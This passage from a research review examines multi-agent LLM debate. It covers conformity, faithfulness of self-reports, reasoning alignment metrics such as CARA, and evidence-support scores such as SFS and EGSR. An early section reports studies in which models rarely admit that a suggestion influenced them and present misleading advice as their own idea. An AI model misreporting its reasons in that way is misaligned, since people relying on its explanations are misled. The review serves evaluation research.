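The studies also attribute changes in agents' conclusions differently. Batra and colleagues measure the effects of a peer's answer and its reasoning separately, each against a prompt with no peers. Hao and colleagues attribute a change to reasoning only if neither asking the agent again nor showing it a peer's answer had already produced that change. If either the answer or the reasoning could have changed an agent's conclusion, the first method counts that agent towards both effects, while the second counts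 it only towards the effect of the answer.

The type of task explains some of the remaining differences between the studies. Zhang and Wu's verifier could find the answer in the passages, so a sound rationale could add little. Hao and colleagues gave their agents no documents to consult and kept only the questions on which the agents disagreed. They also told the agents to reconsider, whereas Qian's agents were instructed not to change a position merely because someone had asked them to. Given these differences, it is not surprising that Hao and colleagues recorded many changes and Qian very few.

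Reasons can matter for opinions as well as facts, however. In the experiments of Batra and colleagues, reasoning accounted for about the same share of the influence on values questions as on knowledge questions, and for Qwen the full responses moved *m* by 1.97 on values questions, compared with 1.95 overall. Qian's agents may have been harder to move because they were more capable models or because they started with firmer and more similar views. These explanations are guesses, because no study has run one design on both sets of models and questions.

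Initial disagreement certainly makes a difference. In twelve-round debates, Batra and colleagues found that 94 to 99 percent of groups that had started out divided became unanimous, against about 36 percent when the agents reconsidered alone. To estimate how much independent evidence such agreement contains, they used

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the three agents in whether they are right. If their errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the group is worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, $\rho$ is 1 and the group is worth one. After twelve rounds of debate, the value was between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone. An explanation that offers the agreement of three debaters as a reason to trust an answer is therefore offering little more than one opinion, whether or not the three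 agree for the same reasons.

### Do agents correctly report why they switched?

None of the four studies compares an agent's own account of why it changed its answer with the measured cause of the change. Zhang and Wu come closest. Their verifier wrote a short note with each judgment. When a corrupted rationale changed the judgment, 65 to 79 percent of the notes mentioned the altered detail, and 94 to 99 percent mentioned some conflict or error. Rerunning the same input changed only 1.5 percent of judgments overall, so the corruption caused nearly all of these changes, and most of the notes mentioned the real cause. But the prompt had told the verifier to look for this kind of problem. Each note also explains a single judgment rather than a change of mind, because the verifier never saw the original rationale.

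An earlier study, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), asked agents about conformity. When six simulated peers gave a wrong answer before the agent replied, GPT-4o missed 24.4 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The study also examined how two open models, Qwen2-72B and Llama3-70B, rationalized answers that had followed the group. An agent's admission that it conformed is informative only if it would have answered differently without the group. One earlier answer is weak evidence of that, because models change so many of their answers when asked again.

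*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by testing faithfulness directly, repeating runs without the information in question. A model answered a question that came with a suggested answer, then stated what it had relied on. The suggestion counted as influential if the model followed it but gave the same answer in at most one of four runs without it. It counted as not influential if the model didn't follow it, or if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it.

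Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 percent, but it also credited the suggestion in 65 percent of the cases where it had made no difference, so its acknowledgment was almost no help in telling the two kinds of case apart. GPT-5.5 did better, with rates of 55 and 23 percent, which means it was right in 55 percent of the first kind of case and 77 percent of the second. Its average of 66 percent was the highest of the eleven models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

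Zhou and colleagues tested the frontier models only with suggestions from a user, although their experiments on smaller open models also included another AI's answer. Agents might report a peer's influence more readily than a user's, since debate prompts invite them to discuss their peers' views. *XYEval* (2026) provides some evidence of the opposite tendency. It gave agents misleading advice from a user and had an LLM judge analyse their running commentary. The agents often presented the advice as their own idea, and they used phrases such as "I think" more than twice as often when the advice was misleading.

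A direct test for debates would combine these methods. A researcher could show each agent its peers' answers with and without the reasoning behind them, repeat each condition several times, and ask the agent why it changed its answer. If an agent credited a peer's argument but switched just as often after seeing only the peer's answer, the argument would not have been needed for the switch, and that part of the agent's explanation would be misleading.

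## When agents agree on an answer, do they agree on the reasons?

A vote compares only the agents' answers, so it doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons. Systems often present agreement as a reason to trust an answer, and readers may also assume that the agents share the same reasons, so that any one agent's rationale explains the group's answer. To compare the reasons, researchers measure alignment, which is how far the agents' rationales resemble or contradict one another. Alignment doesn't measure whether the rationales are faithful or supported by evidence, because it compares them only with each other.

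### Why agreement seems reassuring

Much of the trust in consensus comes from a method for single models. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem from one model and returned the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even very different ones, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. The method counts only the final answers, so it works without checking whether the reasons agree.

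It works less well when the errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the errors are independent, both accept 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7 percent. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

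A single model's agreement with itself can be just as misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80 percent of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones will make fewer of these errors, but asking it the same question repeatedly did little to expose its mistakes.

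*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found full consensus in 85 to 96 percent of model groups, against 51 percent of comparable human groups, so experience with human panels is a poor guide to agreement among agents. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that simply asking the agents again produced about 80 percent of the rise in unanimity after a debate.

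### Three reasons for atropine

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates the problem with three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. The first agent's rationale is that atropine stimulates β1-adrenergic receptors, the second's is that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third's is that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase.

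Atropine is the right drug, and it works by blocking M2 receptors, through which the vagus nerve slows the heart. It does not work by inhibiting acetylcholinesterase, which would strengthen the nerve's signal and tend to slow the heart further. All three agents chose atropine, but a doctor who reads one of their rationales at random has a two-in-three chance of reading a false one. The mechanism would matter for a patient with a transplanted heart, which has lost its vagal nerve supply and usually does not respond to atropine. Only the agent that gave the correct mechanism has a basis for predicting that.

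The example is a schematic, not a transcript. In a milder case from Wang and Yang's logs, two of three agents answering a question about a man in shock from blood loss wrote that the resistance of the blood vessels falls in this condition, when it rises. Both then corrected themselves and chose the right treatment. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports that medical systems neglected contradictions in their reasoning at a rate of 5.48 percent, so the problem occurs in real systems but does not seem typical.

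### How CARA compares rationales

Wang and Yang developed CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment), published in June 2026, to measure how often agents agree on an answer for different reasons. It analyzes finished transcripts in six steps.

1. **Agreement set.** Keep only the agents that voted for the majority answer, and skip the question if there are fewer than two.
2. **Splitting.** Divide each rationale into steps at its numbered items, bullet points or sentences.
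3. **Contradiction check.** Compare every step from one agent with every step from another, using a classifier that estimates whether two statements contradict each other. If it gives a probability above 0.7, the pair of steps scores −1.
4. **Cosine similarity.** Otherwise, convert both steps into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and score the pair by the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.
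5. **Best match.** For each step, keep only its highest score against the other agent's steps.
6. **Averaging.** Average the best matches for each agent, then average the two results. Do this for every pair of agents in the set, and take the mean.

If agents *i* and *j* have $K_i$ and $K_j$ steps, and $a_{kl}$ is the score for step *k* of one against step *l* of the other, the score for the pair is

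$$\text{CARA}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k}\max_{l} a_{kl} + \frac{1}{K_j}\sum_{l}\max_{k} a_{kl}\right]$$

Wang and Yang then add 1 and halve the result, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Here is a small case with invented scores, in which agents A and B both choose atropine:

| | B1: "The slow heartbeat is causing symptoms." | B2: "Atropine stimulates β1 receptors." |
|---|---|---|
| A1: "This bradycardia needs treatment." | 0.90 | 0.50 |
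| A2: "Atropine blocks M2 receptors, not β1 receptors." | 0.54 | −1 (contradiction) |

A's best matches are 0.90 and 0.54, which average 0.72. B's are 0.90 and 0.50, which average 0.70. The pair therefore scores 0.71, or 0.855 after rescaling. If the classifier had missed the contradiction and the two statements about receptors had a cosine similarity of 0.86, the rescaled score would have been 0.94.

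The −1 never enters the average, because A2 matches B1 instead and B2 matches A1. A contradiction lowers the score only by causing a step to be matched with its next-best alternative, and the published averages suggest that the effect is usually very small. For independent answers on one dataset, the average cosine was 0.801, which rescales to 0.90, and the combined score was 0.895, even though the classifier flagged 10.8 percent of the matched steps as contradictions. If each of those had counted as −1, the combined score would have been about 0.80. The combined score is therefore close to a pure measure of similarity in practice, and readers have to check the contradiction rate separately.

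### What happened to the reasons after debate

Wang and Yang gave three agents 500 four-option questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench. The MedThink-Bench questions have about 7.5 options on average and come with reasoning steps written by experts. All three agents ran on Qwen 2.5 72B. Each agent answered independently, read the other two responses, and answered again. Three further agents voted without communicating. Wang and Yang repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions.

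The table shows the Qwen results. Its last two rows are for the Grounded Debate Protocol, a more structured debate that Wang and Yang designed.

| Condition | MedQA similarity | MedQA contradiction rate | MedQA questions excluded (%) | MedThink similarity | MedThink contradiction rate | MedThink questions excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 0.801 | 0.108 | 0.0 | 0.801 | 0.161 | 5.8 |
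| Ordinary debate, before | 0.801 | 0.104 | 0.4 | 0.801 | 0.144 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary debate, after | 0.787 | 0.035 | 15.2 | 0.769 | 0.054 | 14.2 |
| Grounded debate, before | 0.835 | 0.117 | 0.6 | 0.836 | 0.137 | 5.2 |
| Grounded debate, after | 0.912 | 0.098 | 0.4 | 0.914 | 0.127 | 0.4 |

After ordinary debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was also less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. They suggest that agents pressed to revise delete statements that conflict with their peers' statements but don't add shared reasons in their place.

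The size of the effect varied by dataset and model. On MedThink-Bench, ordinary debate lowered the average combined score, relative to independent voting, by 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) with Qwen and 1.32 with Llama. On MedQA it lowered the score by 0.08, too little to distinguish from zero. Debate also made the explanations on MedThink-Bench less complete, with the agents' steps covering 80.2 percent of the experts' points, compared with 88.8 percent for independent voters.

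### How well does the finding hold up?

The fall in contradictions is the less certain half of the result. CARA skips questions without a majority answer, and after ordinary debate it skipped about one in seven. These were probably harder questions with more conflict. When Wang and Yang assigned the worst possible contradiction rate to every skipped question, debate had a higher rate than independent voting, at 0.182 against 0.108 on MedQA and 0.188 against 0.161 on MedThink-Bench.

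The paper reports that the combined score passes the same test, but it gives the skipped questions a low score of 0.50, which favours its conclusion. A stricter test is to calculate how high those questions would have to score to cancel the difference. On MedThink-Bench they would have to score about 0.98, which is implausible for hard questions. On MedQA they would need only 0.91, so the small drop there could easily be an artefact.

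It is also unclear whether the agents split three ways on the skipped questions. Majority accuracy on MedQA after debate was 84.2 percent. If the skipped 15.2 percent counted as wrong, the majority would have been right on about 99 percent of the rest, which is hard to believe. Either the accuracy figure excludes the skipped questions, or many of them had a majority that CARA could not use.

The fall in similarity may also be due to the prompts. In the opening round, the user message included an instruction to think step by step. In the debate round, it included only an instruction to use the other responses and provide an answer, although the general instruction to reason in steps remained in place. Agents may therefore have written less. In a sample of 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5 percent of the agents in the majority gave no usable reasoning steps after ordinary debate. The independent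 voters answered only once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of debate from the effect of the second prompt.

Human ratings give CARA limited support. Three medically trained raters scored 50 pairs of agreeing agents from 1 (contradictory or fundamentally different reasoning) to 5 (nearly identical). Their ratings correlated with the combined score at only 0.26, just short of conventional significance. The correlation with the contradiction rate was 0.14, when it should have been negative. Wang and Yang point out that all 50 pairs had CARA scores between 0.76 and 0.98, a narrow range that tends to weaken correlations. But even the lowest-scoring third received an average rating of 4.00, which the guidelines define as "substantially aligned". In this sample, agents that agreed on an answer mostly agreed on the reasons, and pairs as incompatible as those in the atropine case must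 have been rare.

### The Grounded Debate Protocol

The Grounded Debate Protocol changes only the prompts. Each agent must write its reasoning as a list of claims, each a single clinical statement that could be shown to be false. It must support every claim with a ground, which is a named fact, mechanism or guideline. For example, an agent might claim that a patient has diabetes on the ground that two fasting glucose readings exceeded the diagnostic threshold of 126 mg/dL. In the debate round, each agent must also state whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends specific claims by its peers, and give a counter-ground if it disagrees. The prompt tells agents not to change an answer merely because others disagree.

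Alignment rose sharply compared with ordinary debate, with the combined score higher by 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench with Qwen, and 1.99 with Llama. On MedQA, the format alone produced a gain of 0.62 before any debate, and the round of stances added 1.51. The protocol needs no extra model calls and uses about 9 percent more tokens.

Accuracy did not improve:

| Questions and model | Independent vote (%) | Ordinary debate (%) | Grounded debate (%) |
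|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen | 83.8 | 84.2 | 81.4 |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen | 41.5 | 41.5 | 39.1 |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama | 49.0 | 47.0 | 43.0 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but grounded debate came last all three times, and its deficit against ordinary debate on MedQA was nearly significant (*p* = 0.061). A real loss of two or three points is quite possible.

The gain in alignment may come partly from the shared format. Wang and Yang deleted the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the transcripts and recalculated the scores, which reduced the effect by only 6 to 10 percent. But the rest of the format remained, and an agent that has to take a stance on a peer's claim will usually restate it, which raises the similarity whether or not the claim influenced the agent's answer.

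Other evidence suggests that the improvement goes beyond wording. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the alignment of pairs from grounded debate at 4.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.50 for ordinary debate. Grounded debate also covered 85.6 percent of the experts' points, compared with 80.2 percent for ordinary debate, but the same agents had covered 88.2 percent before debating.

### Are answers with shared reasons more likely to be right?

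Aligned rationales would be useful to a reader if they indicated a correct answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in a later paper, *Unanimously Wrong*. They sampled eight answers per question and studied the MedQA questions on which all eight agreed. Of these 746 agreed answers, 100 were wrong. They expected the eight rationales to cite the same mechanism when the answer was based on knowledge, and to give different justifications when it was based on a shared misconception.

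In one study, agents that agreed on the right answer to a medical question agreed only slightly more on their reasons than agents that agreed on a wrong one. The researchers scored how strongly the rationales' concluding claims implied one another. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 58.7 percent of the time on one set of questions and 61.3 percent on another, where chance is 50 percent. Challenging the answer separated right from wrong more clearly. When the researchers retrieved evidence against the unanimous answer and asked again, the majority abandoned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers across three datasets, but only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones.

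They compared only concluding claims because full rationales about one clinical question share most of their vocabulary whether or not they agree. This shared vocabulary is also a problem for CARA, which compares every step. In Wang and Yang's own checks, pairs of agents that had chosen different answers scored between 0.83 and 0.95, about the same as pairs that agreed.

Comparing lists of key concepts produces the opposite problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Pairs of models agreed on 81.2 percent of the answers, but their concept lists overlapped by only 8.8 percent. If two models each name five concepts and share one, the overlap is 11 percent, so the average pair shared less than one. However, when a single model answered the same question ten times,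 its lists overlapped by only 3 to 14 percent. Most of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore be ordinary variation in which concepts a model lists and how it words them.

### Shared reasons can be unfaithful, and different reasons can be legitimate

Suppose two agents have learned from exam questions to associate atropine with a slow heartbeat, and each then adds the textbook account of M2 receptors. Their rationales are correct and almost identical, so CARA would score them near 1. Neither rationale is faithful, because neither agent used the mechanism to reach its answer. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to produce matching rationalizations, since they learned the same standard explanations.

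When Bolla and colleagues deleted each cited concept from the question, the answer changed for only 23.3 percent of the concepts. Even allowing for the redundancy that affects such tests, the fact that two models cite the same concept does not show that either relied on it. The Grounded Debate Protocol has the same limitation. An agent that follows the majority for some other reason must still supply a ground, and Wang and Yang did not test whether changing a ground would change any answers.

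Conversely, three conflicting rationales can all be faithful. Each agent in the atropine case may be accurately reporting its own belief. If so, a faithful account of the vote would list all three mechanisms and tell the doctor that they conflict.

Different reasons need not conflict. One agent may reject a claim about an event because the date is wrong, and another because the person named was in a different country. Both can be right, and if one objection is mistaken, the other still supports the verdict. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) treats dissimilar reasoning that leads to one conclusion as a sign of robustness, which is close to the original argument for sampling many solutions. That argument applies only if the reasons are compatible and the agents found them independently. The atropine rationales are incompatible, since they are rival accounts of how one drug works.

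Wang and Yang classify "complementary reasoning", in which agents reach an answer by different paths that do not contradict each other, as a severe failure. They used automatic rules to sort the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers from each system. After ordinary debate, 23 of the 50 cases on MedQA and 18 on MedThink-Bench were labelled complementary reasoning, while 2 and 1 were labelled contradictory premises. Under the Grounded Debate Protocol, complementary reasoning disappeared and contradictory premises rose to 12 and 15. Wang and Yang argue that the protocol's structured format exposes contradictions that vague prose would hide, which would help an auditor. But the protocol may also have removed some independent support for correct answers.

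Incompatible reasons can justify the same verdict. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) describes a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts around 1990. A defendant is guilty only if *p* and *q* are both true. One juror believes *p* but not *q*, another believes *q* but not *p*, and the third believes both. The jury acquits by two votes to one, although two jurors believe *p* and two believe *q*. If three agents voted this way, a writer agent that reported the majority view on each issue would produce an argument for conviction. A faithful report would have to say that two agents voted to acquit, each for a reason that the other rejected.

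## Does debate keep explanations supported by the evidence?

Agents can agree on their reasons and still be wrong about what the documents say, so another group of studies checks whether the supplied evidence supports the explanations. Most of these studies call this support "faithfulness", but a high score does not show that the evidence led the system to its answer.

### Debating an explanation after the verdict

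*Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind, Multi-Agent Debate Refinement (MADR). The paper defines faithfulness as factual consistency between an explanation and the evidence. MADR explains verdicts on political claims that a reader can check only by combining several pieces of evidence.

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo receives a claim, the evidence and the verdict, and writes an explanation.
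2. Two debaters look for errors in the explanation and write feedback. One is supposed to work from a list of nine error types, such as invented names and misreported events, and the other to search freely, although the published prompts give both of them the list.
3. Each debater reads the other's feedback and revises its own.
4. A judge agent decides whether the two sets of feedback agree. If they don't, the debaters revise again, up to a fixed limit.
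5. A refiner agent uses both sets of feedback to rewrite the explanation.

Human annotators then checked 20 explanations from each of four methods.

| Method | Explanations without errors (%) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 20 | 25 |
| Chain of thought first | 5 | 42 |
| One agent refining its own text | 20 | 32 |
| MADR | 30 | 17 |

MADR did best, but its 30 percent is only 6 explanations out of 20, compared with 4 for a single prompt. The fall in total errors is more encouraging. As an LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo gave every method an average of at least 4.70 out of 5, so it missed most of the problems that people found.

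In one published example, two debaters reviewed an explanation of a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy had written a list of jokes. The explanation correctly stated that the claim suggests he wrote the list. One debater marked this sentence as an error because Foxworthy had not written it. The other debater adopted the objection in the next round, and the judge declared that the two agreed. They had agreed on a nonexistent error, although the resulting edit was harmless because it only changed "suggests" to "falsely suggests".

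MADR receives the verdict as an input, so its explanation cannot be the reason for that verdict. At best, the explanation could correctly describe how someone else reached the verdict, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether it does. If the verdict were wrong, the debaters could correct the details of the explanation but not the verdict.

### The Supported Faithfulness Score

Shin (2026) argues in *The Reasoning Trap* that debate tends to preserve correct answers but leave the reasoning behind them less well supported by the evidence. To measure this, Shin introduces the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS), which a program calculates in three steps.

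1. GPT-4o splits a text into *N* atomic claims, each a single statement that someone could check separately.
2. The program compares each claim $c_i$ with every passage *e* in the evidence *E*. It measures how similar they are in meaning, using the same cosine measure as CARA, and a classifier decides whether the passage entails the claim (1) or not (0). The claim's score is the highest product of the two.
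3. The program averages the claims' scores.

$$\text{SFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in E}\big[\text{sim}(c_i, e) \times \text{verified}(c_i, e)\big]$$

Suppose that the only passage reads, "In a trial of 200 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did." An agent's explanation contains three claims, to which we give invented similarity values:

| Claim | Similarity | Entailed? | Score |
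|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure more than a placebo. | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The trial enrolled adults. | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The drug is safe for children. | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The SFS is 1.50 / 3, or 0.50. Without the unsupported claim about children, it would be 0.75. The passage fully supports the other two claims, but the score would still be below 1 because the similarity term is lower for text that is worded differently from the evidence or covers only part of a passage.

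Shin describes the SFS as a measure of the reasoning process, partly because 70 percent of paired responses with the same verdict had scores that differed by more than 0.05. This shows that the score measures something other than the verdict, but not necessarily the reasoning process, since two post-hoc rationalizations of one verdict could differ just as much. Shin had also planned to compare the score with human ratings, but the raters agreed too little with one another for the comparison to be informative.

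### What happened to the score in debate

Shin ran 16 methods with GPT-4o on 300 claims from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts. The table shows ten of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | SFS |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 58.8 | 0.349 |
| Single call with retrieved passages | 48.1 | 0.301 |
| Socratic chain of thought (one agent) | 54.1 | 0.221 |
| Socratic Self-Refine (one agent revises its weakest steps) | 21.1 | 0.333 |
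| Internal Socratic (self-questioning without outside evidence) | 35.3 | 0.308 |
| SocraSynth debate | 48.1 | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieved passages | 49.4 | 0.204 |
| DebateCV debate | 51.7 | 0.200 |
| Majority-vote debate | 53.6 | 0.006 |
| Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning | 48.2 | 0.343 |

DebateCV, in which debaters argue for and against a claim, kept 88 percent of the single call's accuracy and 57 percent of its SFS. Majority-vote debate kept 91 percent of the accuracy but only 1.7 percent of the SFS.

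The majority-vote figure mostly reflects the output format, so it does not show that voting made the agents' reasoning worse. Shin notes that this method's output was a verdict of about 30 characters, which leaves almost no claims to score. A single agent told to answer only "true" or "false" would also score close to zero. The agents' earlier messages may have been well supported, and a system that returned one of their rationales with the vote would get that rationale's score.

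This explanation doesn't apply to DebateCV and SocraSynth, whose agents do write arguments, but debate may not have caused their lower scores either. One agent using a Socratic chain of thought scored 0.221, almost as low as SocraSynth. SocraSynth's average score was 0.156 in the first round, 0.125 in the fourth and 0.131 in the fifth, so most of the gap from the single call's 0.349 was present before the agents had exchanged arguments. These round scores are not fully comparable with the table, where SocraSynth scores 0.213 overall, but they suggest that the instructions to argue a case lowered the scores more than the exchange did.

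Unsupported claims can still be true. On FActScore, which measures the share of a text's claims that are true, SocraSynth scored 0.59 and the single call 0.32. The debaters may have added correct background knowledge that the abstracts lacked. Readers couldn't check such additions against the abstracts, but that would be a less serious problem than invented facts.

Shin repeated the experiment on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia. Majority-vote debate again scored almost zero (0.0004). SocraSynth again scored below the single call, but the difference shrank from 1.12 standard deviations on SciFact to 0.09 on FEVER. With so many claims, that difference was still statistically significant, but it is too small to matter much in practice. The write-up also inconsistently describes a method called UDPO as having collapsed to nearly zero alongside majority voting, while the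 full SciFact table gives it an SFS of 0.207.

### Going back to the evidence

Shin's remedy is Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), which replaces argument with questions about the evidence. After an agent gives its initial reasoning, a questioner asks about a weak point in it, such as an unstated assumption. The system retrieves the five most relevant passages, and a checker answers the question from those passages alone, without seeing the original claim or earlier reasoning. The system then updates its verdict. It repeats this process for up to three iterations, stopping early if it meets two of three conditions: enough evidence, a stable verdict and a clear lead in confidence.

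EGSR's SFS was 0.343, or 98 percent of the single call's score. When Shin added misleading passages to the evidence, EGSR's score fell only to 0.324. Unlike MADR, EGSR consults the evidence before it reaches a verdict, so the answers to its questions can influence the result. Shin did not run an intervention test to see whether they did.

The 98 percent is a recovery relative to debate. A single call still had a slightly higher SFS than EGSR and was 10.6 points more accurate. It is also unclear whether returning to the evidence in every round matters, since 90 percent of EGSR runs finished after one iteration.

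Comparing EGSR with Internal Socratic best isolates the effect of consulting evidence. EGSR scored 0.035 higher than Internal Socratic's 0.308, a gain only about a quarter the size of DebateCV's drop below the single call. Socratic Self-Refine, which also relies on the model's own knowledge, scored 0.333 but got almost four out of five verdicts wrong. A method can therefore score well without returning to the evidence, and its explanation can be well supported even when its verdict is wrong.

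The FEVER experiment did not reproduce EGSR's advantage, but it was not a proper test of the method because, to limit costs, Shin had the model generate its own evidence instead of retrieving it.

### An information-theoretic bound

Shin also offers a theorem to explain why debate should erode evidence support. It uses mutual information, $I(E;O)$, which measures how much a text *O* reduces uncertainty about the evidence *E*. Suppose the evidence shows whether a drug worked in men and whether it worked in women, and that the two findings are independent and each equally likely to be yes or no. A text that reports both findings carries two bits of information. If an agent in the next round writes only about men, its text carries one bit. Agents that see only that text cannot recover the finding about women, however long they debate.

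In general, if $O^t$ is all the text from round *t* and each round depends only on the one before, the debate forms a chain

$$E \to O^0 \to O^1 \to O^2 \to \cdots$$

and a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

$$I(E;O^{t+1}) \le I(E;O^t)$$

Shin lists four conditions for the theorem: the agents share one model, they receive the evidence only at the start, each round depends only on the previous round's text, and the system combines their outputs symmetrically. The inequality itself needs only the third condition. It would still hold if the agents used different models, as Shin acknowledges, although a model could add facts about the world that it learned in training.

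A companion theorem covers systems that return to the evidence. If each round keeps the earlier text and adds material $A^{t+1}$ drawn from the evidence, then $I(E;(O^t, A^{t+1})) \ge I(E;O^t)$. The inequality also holds if someone simply appends a quotation from the source to any text, so it does not show that the system used the added material to reach its answer.

### When does the bound apply?

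The theorem does not apply when the agents can still read the evidence, because each round then depends on *E* directly as well as on the previous round's text. Many debates work this way. *Debating Truth* (2025), which introduced DebateCV, prompts both debaters to use the evidence provided and to cite each piece's content and web address. If Shin's version kept the evidence in those prompts, the theorem does not cover the method that produced the main result.

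Even where the chain holds, the theorem doesn't imply that any information is lost. A round can map several possible texts to one output, as a vote or summary does, and still keep all the information about the evidence, so Shin's claim that such a round must lose information is too strong. Suppose an agent reports both drug findings and chooses at random between two phrasings. A summary that standardizes the phrasing maps two texts to one but loses nothing about the evidence. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything relevant to the quantity of interest.

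*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives examples of compression that doesn't affect how well agents can predict an outcome and compression that severely worsens their predictions. In the harmless case, each of three agents reads a sensor that correctly reports a machine's state 70 percent of the time. If the chance of a fault was 50 percent beforehand and two sensors report one, the probability of a fault is 70 percent, whichever sensor disagreed. Reducing the three readings to that number hides which sensor disagreed, but knowing this wouldn't help predict the machine's state. In the experiment, which also gave the agents a shared inspection result, a formula that combined their probability reports recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

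Sharing only probabilities can fail completely when one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can report only a 50 percent chance that they match. Combining those reports doesn't help determine whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connector types would settle it. In a fuller version of this task, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with 60 of 60 when the agents shared the specifications.

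The 70 percent figure is enough for someone deciding whether to stop the machine, but an engineer who wants an explanation of the prediction also needs to know which sensors reported the fault.

The theorem is also about mutual information, which the SFS does not estimate. Suppose a debater reverses every finding in the evidence, writing that the drug failed wherever it worked and worked wherever it failed. Anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the findings exactly, so the text keeps all the information about them, but its SFS would be zero. A text that accurately reports one finding and omits the rest carries less information but can have a high SFS. Shin acknowledges this difference and argues that the SFS and mutual information follow the same pattern across the experiments. But the theorem doesn't require the SFS to fall, so a falling SFS is weak evidence for the theorem's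 explanation.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the same inequality to accuracy. Agents that receive only messages derived from a larger context cannot achieve a lower minimum error rate than an agent with the whole context, because that agent could write the same messages for itself. However, this limit assumes ideal reasoners. A real model may overlook or confuse material in a long context, and a well-chosen message could then help it. *PACE* (2026) adds that the limit does not apply when a task requires separate contexts or outside tools.

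Chu and Shen observed this difference in a lookup task. One agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and the final answer depended on one of them. When Qwen3.5-27B received the whole table in compressed form, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When the agent with the table was first told which entry mattered and sent only that one, the model answered all 25. The model did better with the shorter message even though it contained far less information about the table. With more room to reason, the model also answered all 25 from the full table.

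### Several agents that improve evidence support

In *MAMM-REFINE*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used several agents to correct summaries, and the summaries became more faithful, by which they mean better supported by the source document. The agents detect unsupported sentences, write critiques that identify each error and suggest a fix, and then revise the summary with as few changes as possible.

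Wan and colleagues tested different combinations of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each step. In the final recipe, a GPT-4o agent and a Claude agent debate which sentences are unsupported, two Claude agents choose between candidate critiques, and two GPT-4o agents choose between candidate revisions. The table gives scores out of 100 from MiniCheck, a model that estimates whether a document supports a sentence.

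| Version | News interviews | Council meetings | Chat dialogues | Long answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| All three steps with one GPT-4o agent | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| MAMM-Refine | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

The single agent achieved 60 to 85 percent of the improvement, so dividing the work into steps mattered more than adding agents. Wan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in MiniCheck scores between the bottom two rows.

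Adding agents helped most clearly in detecting unsupported sentences, and only when the agents ran on different models. On summaries of council meetings, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones) was 77.7 percent for Claude alone, 76.1 percent for two Claude agents and 80.2 percent for Claude with GPT-4o.

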